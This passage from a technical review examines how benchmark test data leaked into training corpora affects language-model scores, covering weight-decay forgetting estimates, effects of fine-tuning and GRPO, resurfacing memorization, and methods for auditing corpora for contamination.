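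When developers enlarge a model, they usually enlarge its training corpus as well. At a fixed Chinchilla multiple, doubling the parameters also doubles the corpus, so a fixed number of test-set copies makes up half as large a share of it. The effects of the larger model and the smaller share may largely offset each other, which would explain why Bordt and colleagues found no clear overall trend with size in their compute-optimal models.

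An experiment on a small model should therefore understate how much the same amount of contamination affects a large model. Fine-tuning a full-size model avoids this problem, unless the experimenter uses LoRA, which allows only low-rank changes to the weights and may store less of the test data.

Singh's LoRA simulation shows that many exposures don't guarantee a large effect. The training data contained each task's private answer 64 times, 32 in each of two formats, but accuracy rose by only 3.2 to 10.7 points from about the 25% expected by guessing. The adapters had a rank of 32 and trained for one epoch, and Singh scaled them to between 28% and 44% of full strength, which probably weakened the effect. The answers were also arbitrary, so the models couldn't use existing knowledge to learn them.

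### Learning rate and optimizer state

A test item can change the weights only through the training steps that include it. These steps differ between pretraining and fine-tuning in three ways.

The first reason is that the test item's share of the batch differs. In the pretraining run that Droste and colleagues describe, each batch contains roughly 25 million tokens, so a 100-token item makes up 0.0004% of it. In a fine-tuning batch of 32 equally long samples, the same item makes up about 3% and influences the direction of the update far more.

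The difference in learning rates has the opposite effect. The rate stayed at 0.001 for most of that pretraining run, 50 times the 0.00002 in the *BeyondBench* fine-tuning recipe, so a fine-tuning experiment could understate how far a single pretraining step moves the weights.

The third feature is the state of the optimizer. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. When fine-tuning starts with empty averages, the first gradient determines both, so its size cancels out and every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by almost the full learning rate. Midway through pretraining, the averages already contain gradients from many other texts, so one item changes them only slightly. A fresh optimizer should therefore exaggerate the effect of the first exposures, although experimenters often reduce this by starting with a very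 low learning rate.

Multiplying these differences together doesn't give their exact combined effect, because Adam's rescaling depends on how much gradients vary from batch to batch. The differences should produce errors in both directions, and which error is larger depends on the training recipe.

### Cumulative weight decay

Large models usually train with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Bordt and colleagues use this shrinkage, called weight decay, to estimate how long an old update survives. The update at step t is:

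θ(t) = (1 − γ(t) × λ) × θ(t−1) − γ(t) × g(t)

Here, θ stands for the weights, γ for the learning rate, λ for the weight decay setting and g for the gradient after Adam's averaging and rescaling. Applying the rule twice gives:

θ(2) = (1 − γ(2)λ) × (1 − γ(1)λ) × θ(0) − (1 − γ(2)λ) × γ(1)g(1) − γ(2)g(2)

The second step has multiplied the first update, γ(1)g(1), by 1 − γ(2)λ. Each later step multiplies it by another such factor. The fraction of an update from step t₁ that remains at step t₂ is therefore the product:

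w(t₁, t₂) = (1 − γ(t₁+1)λ) × (1 − γ(t₁+2)λ) × … × (1 − γ(t₂)λ)

Bordt and colleagues call this the cumulative weight decay. Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), the product is at most e^(−λ × γ_avg × T), where T is the number of steps between t₁ and t₂, and γ_avg is the average learning rate over them. The remaining fraction is thus no more than f once:

T ≥ ln(1/f) / (λ × γ_avg)

With a weight decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, reducing an update to 1% of its original size takes at most ln(100) / 0.00003, or about 153,500 steps. Over 1,000 fine-tuning steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same weight decay removes about 0.1% of the update. Reducing it to 1% at that learning rate would take about 4.6 million steps.

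Weight decay shrinks useful knowledge as well as memorized test answers. Later text keeps reinforcing grammar and common facts, but not a leaked question that never appears again. A simulation that ends with a short fine-tuning stage reproduces almost none of this decay, so it should overstate how much of an early leak the model retains.

The learning rate affects both the original size of an update and how quickly it decays. The example here is a run of 500,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that falls from 0.0003 to zero on a cosine schedule. The last column is the product of the two before it, and shows an update's direct contribution to the final weights relative to an undecayed update at the peak learning rate.

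| Point in the run | Learning rate, share of peak | Fraction left at the end | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 4% | 3% |
| 60% | 35% | 48% | 17% |
| 90% | 2% | 99% | 2% |

In this example, an update at 60% of the run contributes far more than the other two. In a run of 150,000 steps with the same settings, updates at 30% and 60% would contribute about equally, because the earlier one would have less time to decay.

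These figures don't directly predict score inflation. In the translation experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues, concentrated leaks 90% of the way through training had a stronger final effect than those at 30% or 60%, even though the learning rate was low by then. Weight decay evidently accounts for only part of forgetting.

### Why measured forgetting is faster

Bordt and colleagues tested how weight decay affects forgetting in a 124-million-parameter model that had already trained on contaminated data. They continued training with four weight decay settings and tracked the model's remaining advantage on questions it had seen 144 times. Forgetting was faster with stronger decay, but it occurred even without any, and it always outpaced the cumulative weight decay.

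The formula gives how much of an update remains in the sum over time, but not what the other updates do. Many texts share the same weights, so a later update can cancel the effect of an earlier one even though the earlier term remains in the sum. For example, learning to predict a new text might make a memorized continuation less probable.

Later updates are more likely to interfere in this way if they come from new text. This could explain why the model did not completely forget the leaked questions when Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens. A simulation that follows the leak with many passes over a small clean dataset may therefore overstate how much a model would retain after training on fresh web text. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the main forgetting experiment with a newer architecture, OLMo 2, and again found that a model can forget leaked questions during training.

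An update can still affect the model indirectly after its own term in the sum has fully decayed. The gradient at each step depends on the current weights, which depend on all earlier steps. If a leaked question changes the weights at step 1,000, the gradients at step 1,001 and every later step will differ from those in a clean run. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that such indirect effects are possible, which is why they compared the formula with measured forgetting.

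Low accuracy at one checkpoint is also weak evidence that the model retains nothing from the test data. Duan and colleagues (2025), as described by Schaeffer and colleagues, found that memorized sequences can persist undetected in a model and reappear later.

#### The estimate for Llama 3 405B

The cumulative weight decay depends only on the learning-rate schedule and the decay setting, so researchers can calculate it for models they can't afford to train. Bordt and colleagues found that updates from the first 40% of training for OLMo-7B, and the first 10% for Meta's Llama 3 405B, had decayed to practically zero by the end. They conclude that both models have probably forgotten the data from those periods.

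They describe this analysis as heuristic. It assumes that forgetting is at least as fast as the decay, which they tested directly only on the 124-million-parameter model. A model more than 3,000 times as large might retain more through the training path. They also assumed a weight decay of 0.1 for Llama 3 405B. Even if the estimate is correct, it covers only the first tenth of training, so it doesn't show that test data leaked later was also forgotten.

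The method can be imprecise. In their small model, even the random starting weights had not fully decayed by the end of the 15-times-optimal run, but the model had completely forgotten the leaked questions long before then. Slow decay therefore doesn't mean that a model has retained the leaked data, and it is only a working assumption that fast decay means forgetting.

### Spacing of copies

In two of the three sets of pretraining experiments on timing, copies of the test data spread evenly through training had a stronger final effect than copies placed late. If every copy had the same effect and that effect only faded, the latest copies would always matter most, so some copies must contribute more than others.

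Copies of a test item may have less effect when they are close together because the gradient shrinks as the model learns the item. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1. Its size is 0.5 when p is 50%, but only 0.01 if several repetitions in quick succession raise p to 99%, so the next copy changes the model little. After a long gap, the model has partly forgotten the item, and another copy produces a larger gradient. This explanation fits the results, but the contamination experiments did not test it.

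The learning-rate schedule may also explain the difference. When copies of the test data are spread evenly through training, some appear in the middle of the run, when an update can be both large and recent enough that later training doesn't erase it.

In a fine-tuning run on 1,000 test items in batches of 32, the model sees each item again after about 31 steps. If 12 copies of an item are evenly spread over 500,000 pretraining steps, the gap between copies is about 40,000 steps. Fine-tuning should therefore understate the lasting effect of each copy, though a test right after the last copy may overstate the final score.

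### Mixing a small dataset in early or training on it afterwards

Most contamination studies use either pretraining or fine-tuning, and they also differ in their models and test sets. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a DatologyAI paper on specialised models, offers a closer comparison by testing two ways of using a small dataset. The researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text, with or without repeated material from music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on the same specialised dataset of about 300 million tokens.

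The researchers measured overfitting as the gap in loss between the specialised training text and unseen text of the same kind. This resembles comparing leaked and unleaked questions, but with loss instead of benchmark scores. One model saw the music data 33 times during pretraining, at a dose of 5%, yet it overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model seeing the data for the first time.

The number of passes before a model's loss on unseen music began to rise also depended on the dose. In fine-tuning, where the dose was 100%, the loss began to rise after about five passes. With a 10% dose in pretraining, it began to rise at around 50 billion tokens, or about 17 passes. A 5% dose was still among the best settings after 33 passes. The learning rates and starting weights also differed, so dose may not explain the whole difference.

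Surrounding text can limit memorization because training has to reduce the loss on both kinds of data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) gives the objective for fine-tuning with a share p of pretraining data:

mixed loss = (1 − p) × loss on the fine-tuning data + p × loss on the pretraining data

The second term penalises changes that make the model worse at predicting general text. A simulation without general text lacks this penalty, so it should overstate memorization. Adding some general text only partly corrects this. When the DatologyAI researchers mixed 10% or 20% general text into fine-tuning, overfitting slowed, but the models that had seen the specialised data in pretraining still did better on unseen text.

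General text offers much less protection when the dataset is as small as a benchmark. The researchers also tried a 3-million-token subset of the music data, about twice the size of the MATH test set. Even a dose of 0.1% repeated the subset about 67 times during 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and the models overfitted before pretraining ended. Introducing the subset only in the last 20 billion tokens, at a dose of 1%, gave the same number of repetitions and also caused severe overfitting. A low dose can therefore involve heavy repetition, and a simulation that did nothing more than insert three copies of the data would understate such a leak.

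*The Finetuner's Fallacy* models the loss on unseen text as the sum of the training loss and the gap:

training loss = A × T^b + C, with b below zero

gap = G × T^h, with h above zero

T is the number of pretraining tokens. A is the same for all doses, while b, C, G and h vary with the dose. At a fixed dose, a longer run contains more copies of the test data, so the gap grows with T. The contamination experiments on overtraining kept the number of copies fixed instead. If real leaks grow in proportion to the corpus, they are closer to the fixed-dose case, and longer training could increase memorization instead of diluting it.

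## How later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the effect

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant before most people use it, usually with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the scores they advertise are mostly the assistant's. If this post-training widens or narrows the gap between a contaminated model and an otherwise identical uncontaminated one, then the inflation measured on the base model is the wrong correction for the published score.

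Unlike supervised fine-tuning, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, doesn't need good answers for the model to imitate. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

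Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within limits on how far one update can move the model. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore mostly strengthens answers that the model already produces some of the time.

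In the experiments below, post-training used no test questions. Any change in inflation must therefore be an indirect effect of training on other material.

### A gap that closes and reopens

Kocyigit and Yildirim tested how post-training changes the effect of contamination. They continued pretraining four base models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, on 25 billion tokens each. In the contaminated version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. More than 23 billion tokens of clean text followed. They then trained the contaminated and clean models on the benchmarks' official training sets, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with GRPO.

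The researchers would have preferred to scatter the test items through a full pretraining run, but wrote that "due to compute constraints, we ran our experiments as extended pre-training runs." They kept the learning rate at the low level typical of the end of pretraining, which weakens both the effect of the leaked items and the later forgetting.

The contaminated models' scores jumped during the leak, more on MBPP than on GSM8K, and then fell back to about the level of the clean models. After post-training, the gap reopened. It exceeded 2 points for every reported model and benchmark except the smallest Qwen model after supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K. The same model had the largest gap, about 4 points, after GRPO. For the other models, supervised fine-tuning widened the gap more than GRPO did. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that training on clean text had hidden the leaked information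 without erasing it.

These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so if both models score about 60%, the formula behind the published error bars gives a margin of about 3.7 points either way on the gap between them. This probably overstates the error from the limited number of questions, because the formula treats the two scores as independent even though both models answer the same questions. But the formula leaves out variation between training runs with different random seeds, which could be just as important. The near-zero gap before post-training is equally uncertain. The best evidence for a real effect is that nearly all the gaps have the same sign, although the fine-tuning and GRPO results for each model aren't independent, because they start from the same pair of checkpoints.

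#### Memory or a better model

Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the contaminated models on two unleaked benchmarks, GSMPlus and HumanEval, to see whether the models had become better at mathematics and programming. Supervised fine-tuning widened the gap only on the leaked benchmarks. GRPO also produced a gap, though a smaller one, on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which suggests that the models had learned something more general from the leaked problems.

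The difference between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO grew with model size. After supervised fine-tuning, larger models gained more from the leak on GSM8K than on GSMPlus. After GRPO, this extra gain on GSM8K shrank as models grew and became negative.

GSMPlus is a weak control for memorization because its problems are edited versions of GSM8K problems, and remembering an original might help a model solve the edited version. HumanEval doesn't have this problem. The format of the training examples may also matter. The leaked items, the evaluation and the fine-tuning examples all used the same prompt template, while GRPO trained the models to put their reasoning and answers between special tags. Supervised fine-tuning may have revealed more of the contamination's effect than GRPO did because it reinforced the template used in the leaked items, though no experiment has tested this.

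### Fine-tuning after a leak in pretraining itself

Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch with different numbers of copies of the MATH test set, then fine-tuned them on the MATH training set. They measured the loss on the test solutions before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the loss for models pretrained with fewer than 10 copies, made no difference at 10, and raised the loss significantly above 10.

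The rise in loss is surprising, because fine-tuning on competition mathematics should make a model better at predicting it. To explain the rise, Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss on problems altered to have new numbers, which the models had never seen. Fine-tuning lowered this loss in 14 of 17 conditions, by up to 2.8 natural-log units per token. They interpret this as the models learning the task while forgetting the memorized solutions. On this account, a clean model's loss falls because it has no solutions to forget. A heavily contaminated model already predicts the test solutions almost perfectly, so learning the task can lower its loss only a little, while forgetting the solutions can raise it a lot.

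The result implies that fine-tuning narrows the gap in loss at high contamination, because the clean model's loss falls while the contaminated model's rises. The gap doesn't necessarily close, however. For example, if the contaminated model's loss rose from 0.1 to 1 and the clean model's fell from 4 to 2, the contaminated model would still predict the test solutions much better.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that developers might treat a drop in test performance after fine-tuning as a sign that the model is losing its contamination. The drop could also have ordinary causes, such as a poorly chosen learning rate. The evidence comes from one run per condition on models with at most 344 million parameters.

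#### Code models

In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning on a much larger scale, using programming tasks. They pretrained two small models from scratch, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and a GPT-2 model with 150 million parameters, on Java or Python functions, with and without the test sets of several tasks. Pretraining made 20 passes over the data, so the contaminated models saw each leaked item 20 times. Fine-tuning then made 50 passes over up to 100,000 clean examples for each task.

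After fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the contaminated and clean models on any task, even when the leaked data paired each input with its correct output. But GPT-2's scores before fine-tuning show that it had memorized a good deal. The table gives its CrystalBLEU scores, which measure overlap with the reference code but ignore the most common sequences.

| Task | Clean, before fine-tuning | Contaminated, before | Clean, after fine-tuning | Contaminated, after |
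|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate Java to C# | 21.0 | 34.8 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| Translate Python to Java | 11.4 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| Write Java from a description | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Write Python from a description | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

In the first row, fine-tuning raised the clean model's score by about 10 points and lowered the contaminated model's by about 4. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in loss, so learning the task while forgetting the answers can affect scores as well as loss. The last two rows are much less informative, because GPT-2 could barely do these tasks.

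Yang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with only 500 examples. The contaminated GPT-2 still had an advantage after one pass and, on almost all the tasks, after five. The advantage gradually disappeared as training continued for up to 50 passes. Light fine-tuning may therefore leave score inflation that heavier fine-tuning would remove.

They also looked for natural leaks in two larger models that had only been pretrained, LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and StarCoder with 15.5 billion. They compared 100 examples per task from the models' training corpora with versions that had renamed functions and variables. The models scored 6% to 22% higher, in relative terms, on the original pairs. Renaming could account for some of that difference if it made the code less natural. The difference was not significant when the corpus contained only the inputs, only the outputs, or both in separate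 places, much as Kocyigit and colleagues found for leaked translations.

### Whether forgotten test data can resurface

The reopened gap suggests that a model can keep information that an ordinary test doesn't detect. Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorizing an example and exploiting it already allowed for this. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), on private data in language models, uses "hidden" to mean only that direct prompts rarely recover a memory, which could be true whether the memory was deleted or is still intact.

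Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text containing email addresses, each inserted once, and repeatedly checked which addresses they could get the model to produce. The model produced some addresses, stopped producing them, and then produced them again when later training text shared fragments with them.

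Borkar and colleagues studied 177 addresses that the model began to produce only some time after seeing them. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated that stage of training, the model produced only 10 of them. A benchmark's training set could have a similar effect on its leaked test set, since both contain similarly worded problems. But the model had seen these addresses in recent fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how long a leak from early pretraining would remain recoverable.

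#### Rewards that carry no information

Some of the strongest evidence that a real pretraining leak can resurface during reinforcement learning comes from Qwen2.5 models, which improve on well-known mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards are random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues traced this to contamination in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test set, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems in a benchmark released after the model.

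Training with random rewards raised the Qwen model's score on MATH-500 but gave no reliable improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards helped. Wu and colleagues infer that such training prompts the model to retrieve memorized answers. They also found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the test's chat template, since it already scored much better without the template before training.

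In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside the model. As training with wrong rewards went on, the Qwen model became better at predicting MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of the problems. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The researchers copied internal activations from the trained model into the original and located the change mainly in layers 18 to 20. Scaling certain neurons there strengthened or weakened the effect. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions that improved for other reasons.

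Random rewards can also help where no leak is possible. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 on newly generated mathematics problems. Checkpoints from pretraining gained little from random rewards, but some runs from midtraining checkpoints gained a lot. One midtraining checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% even though random tokens had replaced the questions in its training prompts, leaving only the instructions. The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and average gains in their other experiments were much smaller.

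Mao and colleagues also report two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After training with the same correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%. Models with equal scores before post-training can therefore score differently afterwards, even without a leak. This offers another explanation for the gap that Kocyigit and Yildirim saw reopen. Five copies of well-formatted problems may have made the contaminated models easier to train, without leaving any retrievable answers. That would fit the GRPO results, which extended to benchmarks that had not leaked, though retrieval better fits the results after supervised fine-tuning, which were confined to the leaked benchmarks.

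The Qwen findings also cast doubt on the baseline. If the original pretraining data of the smaller Qwen2.5 models included GSM8K, the "clean" twin was contaminated too, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of the leak. This is only a possibility, because Wu and colleagues tested larger models and other benchmarks. The Gemma models gave similar results.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies seem to disagree about whether fine-tuning exposes a leak or removes it, but they differ in so many ways that all of their results could be correct.

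| Study | Parameters | Leak | Clean text after the leak | Measure | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocyigit and Yildirim | 0.5 to 4 billion | 5 copies in continued pretraining | 23 billion tokens | Correct answers | Gap reopens to 2 points or more |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34 to 344 million | Different numbers of copies, throughout pretraining | Little or none | Loss on the test solutions | Loss falls below 10 copies, rises above |
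| Yang and colleagues, GPT-2 | 150 million | 20 copies, throughout pretraining | Little or none | Overlap with the reference | Gap disappears after heavy fine-tuning |

Schaeffer and colleagues point to how the leak entered the model, through continued pretraining in one case and pretraining in the other. This may well matter, because a leak at a low learning rate near the end of training could affect the model differently from one present from the start. But the number of copies is a simpler explanation. Five copies fall on the side of the threshold where fine-tuning also lowered the test loss in the MATH experiments, so the two results don't directly conflict.

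The difference in dose is even greater. If a GSM8K problem and its solution take up 200 tokens, five copies of the test set make up about 0.005% of the 25 billion tokens. Ten copies of MATH made up between 0.2% and 2.1% of the training data, depending on the model. A model that has memorized whole solutions has much more to forget than one that has retained very little of them.

Kocyigit and Yildirim report the gap between two models after post-training, while the MATH experiment compares each model's loss before and after. A contaminated model's loss could therefore increase while its lead in accuracy also increases. Loss on a reference solution also rises when a model starts to word its correct solution differently, which wouldn't affect its accuracy.

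Model size probably contributes too. The models in the MATH experiment could solve almost no new problems, so fine-tuning had little ability to build on. Qwen and Gemma could already solve many, and might need only a weak memory to get a few more right. The experiment with 500 examples shows that the amount of fine-tuning also matters. The GPT-2 experiment shows how a visible advantage fades, but it doesn't test whether a hidden one can return, because the leak continued throughout pretraining and its effect was still plainly visible when fine-tuning began.

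### An experiment to separate the explanations

To settle the matter, researchers would have to vary these factors one at a time. They could pretrain a model large enough to solve some GSM8K problems it hasn't trained on, and randomly divide the test questions into a leaked half and a withheld half. One version would train on no test questions. A second would train on the leaked half partway through pretraining, and a third would train on it only in continued pretraining after the main run had ended. Both contaminated versions would train on the same number of copies of the leaked questions, followed by the same amount of clean text, and the clean version would train for just as long.

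Each version would then go through supervised fine-tuning and, separately, GRPO on the official training set. The researchers would measure both loss and accuracy at regular intervals, on the leaked questions, the withheld questions and versions with new numbers. They would need to repeat the experiment with 5 and 100 copies, at two model sizes and with several random seeds. The results would point to different explanations:

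| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The gap reopens only in the version that saw the leak in continued pretraining | The simulation creates the effect |
| The gap reopens with 5 copies and shrinks with 100, wherever the leak occurred | The number of copies |
| The gap reopens early in post-training and then closes | The amount of post-training |
| Loss on leaked questions rises while the lead in accuracy grows | The choice of measure |
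| Scores rise equally on leaked and withheld questions | A model that is easier to train, or knowledge shared between questions |

The Hubble models would allow a partial version of this experiment without new pretraining. Researchers could take the model that Wei and colleagues contaminated only in the first quarter of training and fine-tune it, alongside its standard twin, on clean examples from one of the inserted benchmarks. If the contaminated model again scored higher on the items it had seen, that would be direct evidence that the effect of a leak in pretraining can resurface. The experiment couldn't settle the disagreement over written mathematics, however, because the models have only 1 billion parameters and the tests are mostly multiple-choice.

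## What test data looks like in real training corpora

Insertion experiments usually give a model complete test questions with correct answers, in the test's exact format. A real corpus may contain only half a question, a forum thread about it, or a similar exercise written independently. Researchers audit a corpus by searching it for such text, and the results depend heavily on how they search.

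### Matching sequences of words

Most audits look for n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. For example, an invented test question might read, "A baker sells 14 loaves before noon and twice as many after lunch. How many loaves does she sell that day?" Its 21 words contain nine 13-grams, which cover words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14, and so on through words 9 to 21. The auditor removes punctuation and checks whether any of them occurs in the corpus.

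| Wording on a web page | Matching 13-grams | Matching 8-grams | Longest match, as a share of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 of 9 | 14 of 14 | 100% |
| "that day" becomes "in total" | 7 of 9 | 12 of 14 | 90% |
| "lunch" becomes "midday" | 0 of 9 | 6 of 14 | 57% |

"Lunch" is the thirteenth word of the question and appears in all nine of its 13-grams, so replacing it hides the question from a 13-gram search, but an 8-gram search still finds it. Singh and colleagues tested lengths from 8 to 20 tokens and found that 8 worked best on nearly all their benchmarks. Searches for longer sequences missed leaks, as did searches that ignored sequences occurring only once in the corpus.

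Short sequences also match ordinary phrases. In one scan for *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, 111,089 lines of training data matched a benchmark, but 86% of them matched only text too generic to identify a test item. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a search that skips any n-gram with more than 10,000 occurrences in the corpus. On inspection, n-grams with more than about 300 occurrences seemed to be common phrases rather than benchmark text, so the 10,000 cutoff errs towards removing too much.

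The format of a benchmark can also cause a search to miss test data. Ettinger and colleagues built a matching tool called decon for Olmo 3. Its first version missed items from the reading benchmark SQuAD v2 because of a preprocessing fault. It also mishandled DROP, another reading benchmark, whose short questions refer to a long passage. Other developers have since adopted the tool with their own settings. *K2-Horizon* describes a version that gives rare sequences more weight and deletes the whole document when the match is strong enough. This version still misses paraphrases and translations.

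Contamination rates are hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing web data, reports exact or near-exact overlap in 243 of about 62 million documents, or 0.0004%. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) flagged 0.13% of the 630 million documents in DCLM, a widely used web corpus. That rate is more than 300 times as high. The corpora differ, but Kim and colleagues also used a looser rule, flagging any document that shared a single 13-gram with any of 12 benchmarks, including the benchmarks' reading passages.

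#### The longest match

One shared phrase is weak evidence of a leak, so some auditors measure the longest stretch of text that a test item shares with the corpus. Singh and colleagues compared four scoring methods and found this one worked best overall. Methods that add up all the matches can combine unrelated fragments from different documents, especially in mathematics exercises, which are full of stock phrases. But a small edit in the middle of a question can cut the longest match in half.

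Bordt and colleagues applied this measure to the 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, an educational web corpus, from which they had drawn their training data. Few questions outside BoolQ, MMLU and ARC-Easy overlapped much with the corpus. Even a nearly complete match may not reveal the answer. One web page contained an ARC-Easy question about insulating an icehouse and all four options, but did not mark the correct one. In BoolQ, the overlap was often in the passage that accompanies the question, and that passage is the same whether the answer is yes or no.

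In machine translation, the examples that Kocyigit and colleagues dropped for overlap made up 6.7% of their test sets, despite a strict matching rule.

### Searching a whole corpus

An item counts as leaked if it appears anywhere in the text searched, so the share of leaked items grows as more text is searched. Kim and colleagues searched a sample of up to one million DCLM documents and found that 0.64% of MMLU items had at least one 13-gram in it. *Gaperon* reports that 24% of MMLU questions appear word for word in OLMo 2's training data, which includes DCLM. The matching rules differ, but much of the gap probably comes from searching all the training data instead of a small sample.

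Gaperon used Infini-gram, a search index for very large corpora. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find and count them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. The search is fast, but it matches only exact text, so it misses questions with different formatting and flags generic ones such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

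Some MMLU matches came from an educational website that contained a large part of the benchmark's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. The developers also searched for HellaSwag items taken from WikiHow, using the last sentence of the prompt and the correct ending. They found 19% of these items, which occurred a median of 12 times. That count is well within the range that insertion experiments cover, although most of those experiments use far smaller corpora than OLMo 2's.

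### Quality filters

Developers often keep only the web pages that a quality classifier rates highly. To test how this affects leaked benchmark items, the Gaperon developers planted 35 of them among 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked all the documents with four classifiers. The items came from MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), and each was a separate document that included its answer options and solution.

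The DCLM classifier, which helped select OLMo 2's training data, ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5% of documents. A developer who keeps only that 5% would have the same number of copies of such items, but they would be about 20 times as common in the remaining text. If the developer then repeats the filtered text or filters more web pages in the same way to get more tokens, the model will also see more copies.

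The classifier learned to distinguish instruction data and popular Reddit explanations from general web text, so it may favour short questions with direct answers. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which scores educational value, also ranked benchmark items fairly high. Gaperon's own classifier, which scores general writing quality, did not raise their ranking much.

This could explain why the share of MMLU questions in the training data rose from 1% for OLMo 1 to 24% for OLMo 2, but the two corpora differ in other ways. The planted items were cleaner than many real leaks, and a classifier might rate a test question much lower if it were buried in a long forum thread.

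### Searching by meaning

Embedding search can find reworded items. The auditor compares the embeddings of two texts, written here as the vectors a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 if the vectors point in nearly the same direction, which usually means that the texts have similar content. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used this method to search about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text for semantic duplicates, which are texts with equivalent or nearly equivalent content in different words. Their paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, was previously titled *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*.

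For each item in two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, researchers selected the most similar 0.1% of the training texts. A language model then checked either the 100 closest of these or a random 100 for duplicates of the item. A stronger model rechecked the duplicates the first model found, and the researchers annotated 190 cases by hand to validate the process.

Every MBPP item and 75.9% of CodeForces items had at least one semantic duplicate among the 100 closest texts. For 28.4% of CodeForces items, the single closest text was a duplicate. The search found no duplicates of the reasoning benchmark MuSR. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of 70% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, which an ordinary n-gram search could have found.

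Different problems on the same subject can also have similar vectors, so the method needs a judge. The judge sometimes misclassified CodeForces matches that covered more than the test problem.

A semantic duplicate may also have been written independently of the benchmark. One MBPP item is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a common exercise that many programmers have written on their own. Such a text can help a model on the test, but it is not leaked test data. The 100% figure therefore partly reflects how common MBPP's exercises are.

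*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia models, describes a similar process for removing test data. N-gram and embedding searches find candidates, and a language model then labels each one as a direct copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer, a leaked method or a harmless similarity in style.

### Training on semantic duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues report that semantic duplicates raised scores by up to 22 points. In their controlled experiments, they trained LoRA adapters on Olmo 3 Instruct, a finished 7-billion-parameter model, rather than pretraining a model. The training data were exact or reworded copies of half of a benchmark's items, with worked solutions by a stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives accuracy in percent on the copied half and on the other half.

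| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Exact copies: leaked half | Exact copies: other half | Best reworded copies: leaked half | Best reworded copies: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, scores rose equally on the leaked and unleaked halves, so memorized answers can't explain the gain. The models probably learned the type of problem or the method in the worked solutions, but they did not improve on a related benchmark of detective puzzles. On MBPP, exact copies mainly raised scores on the leaked half, while reworded copies raised scores on both halves and increased the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%.

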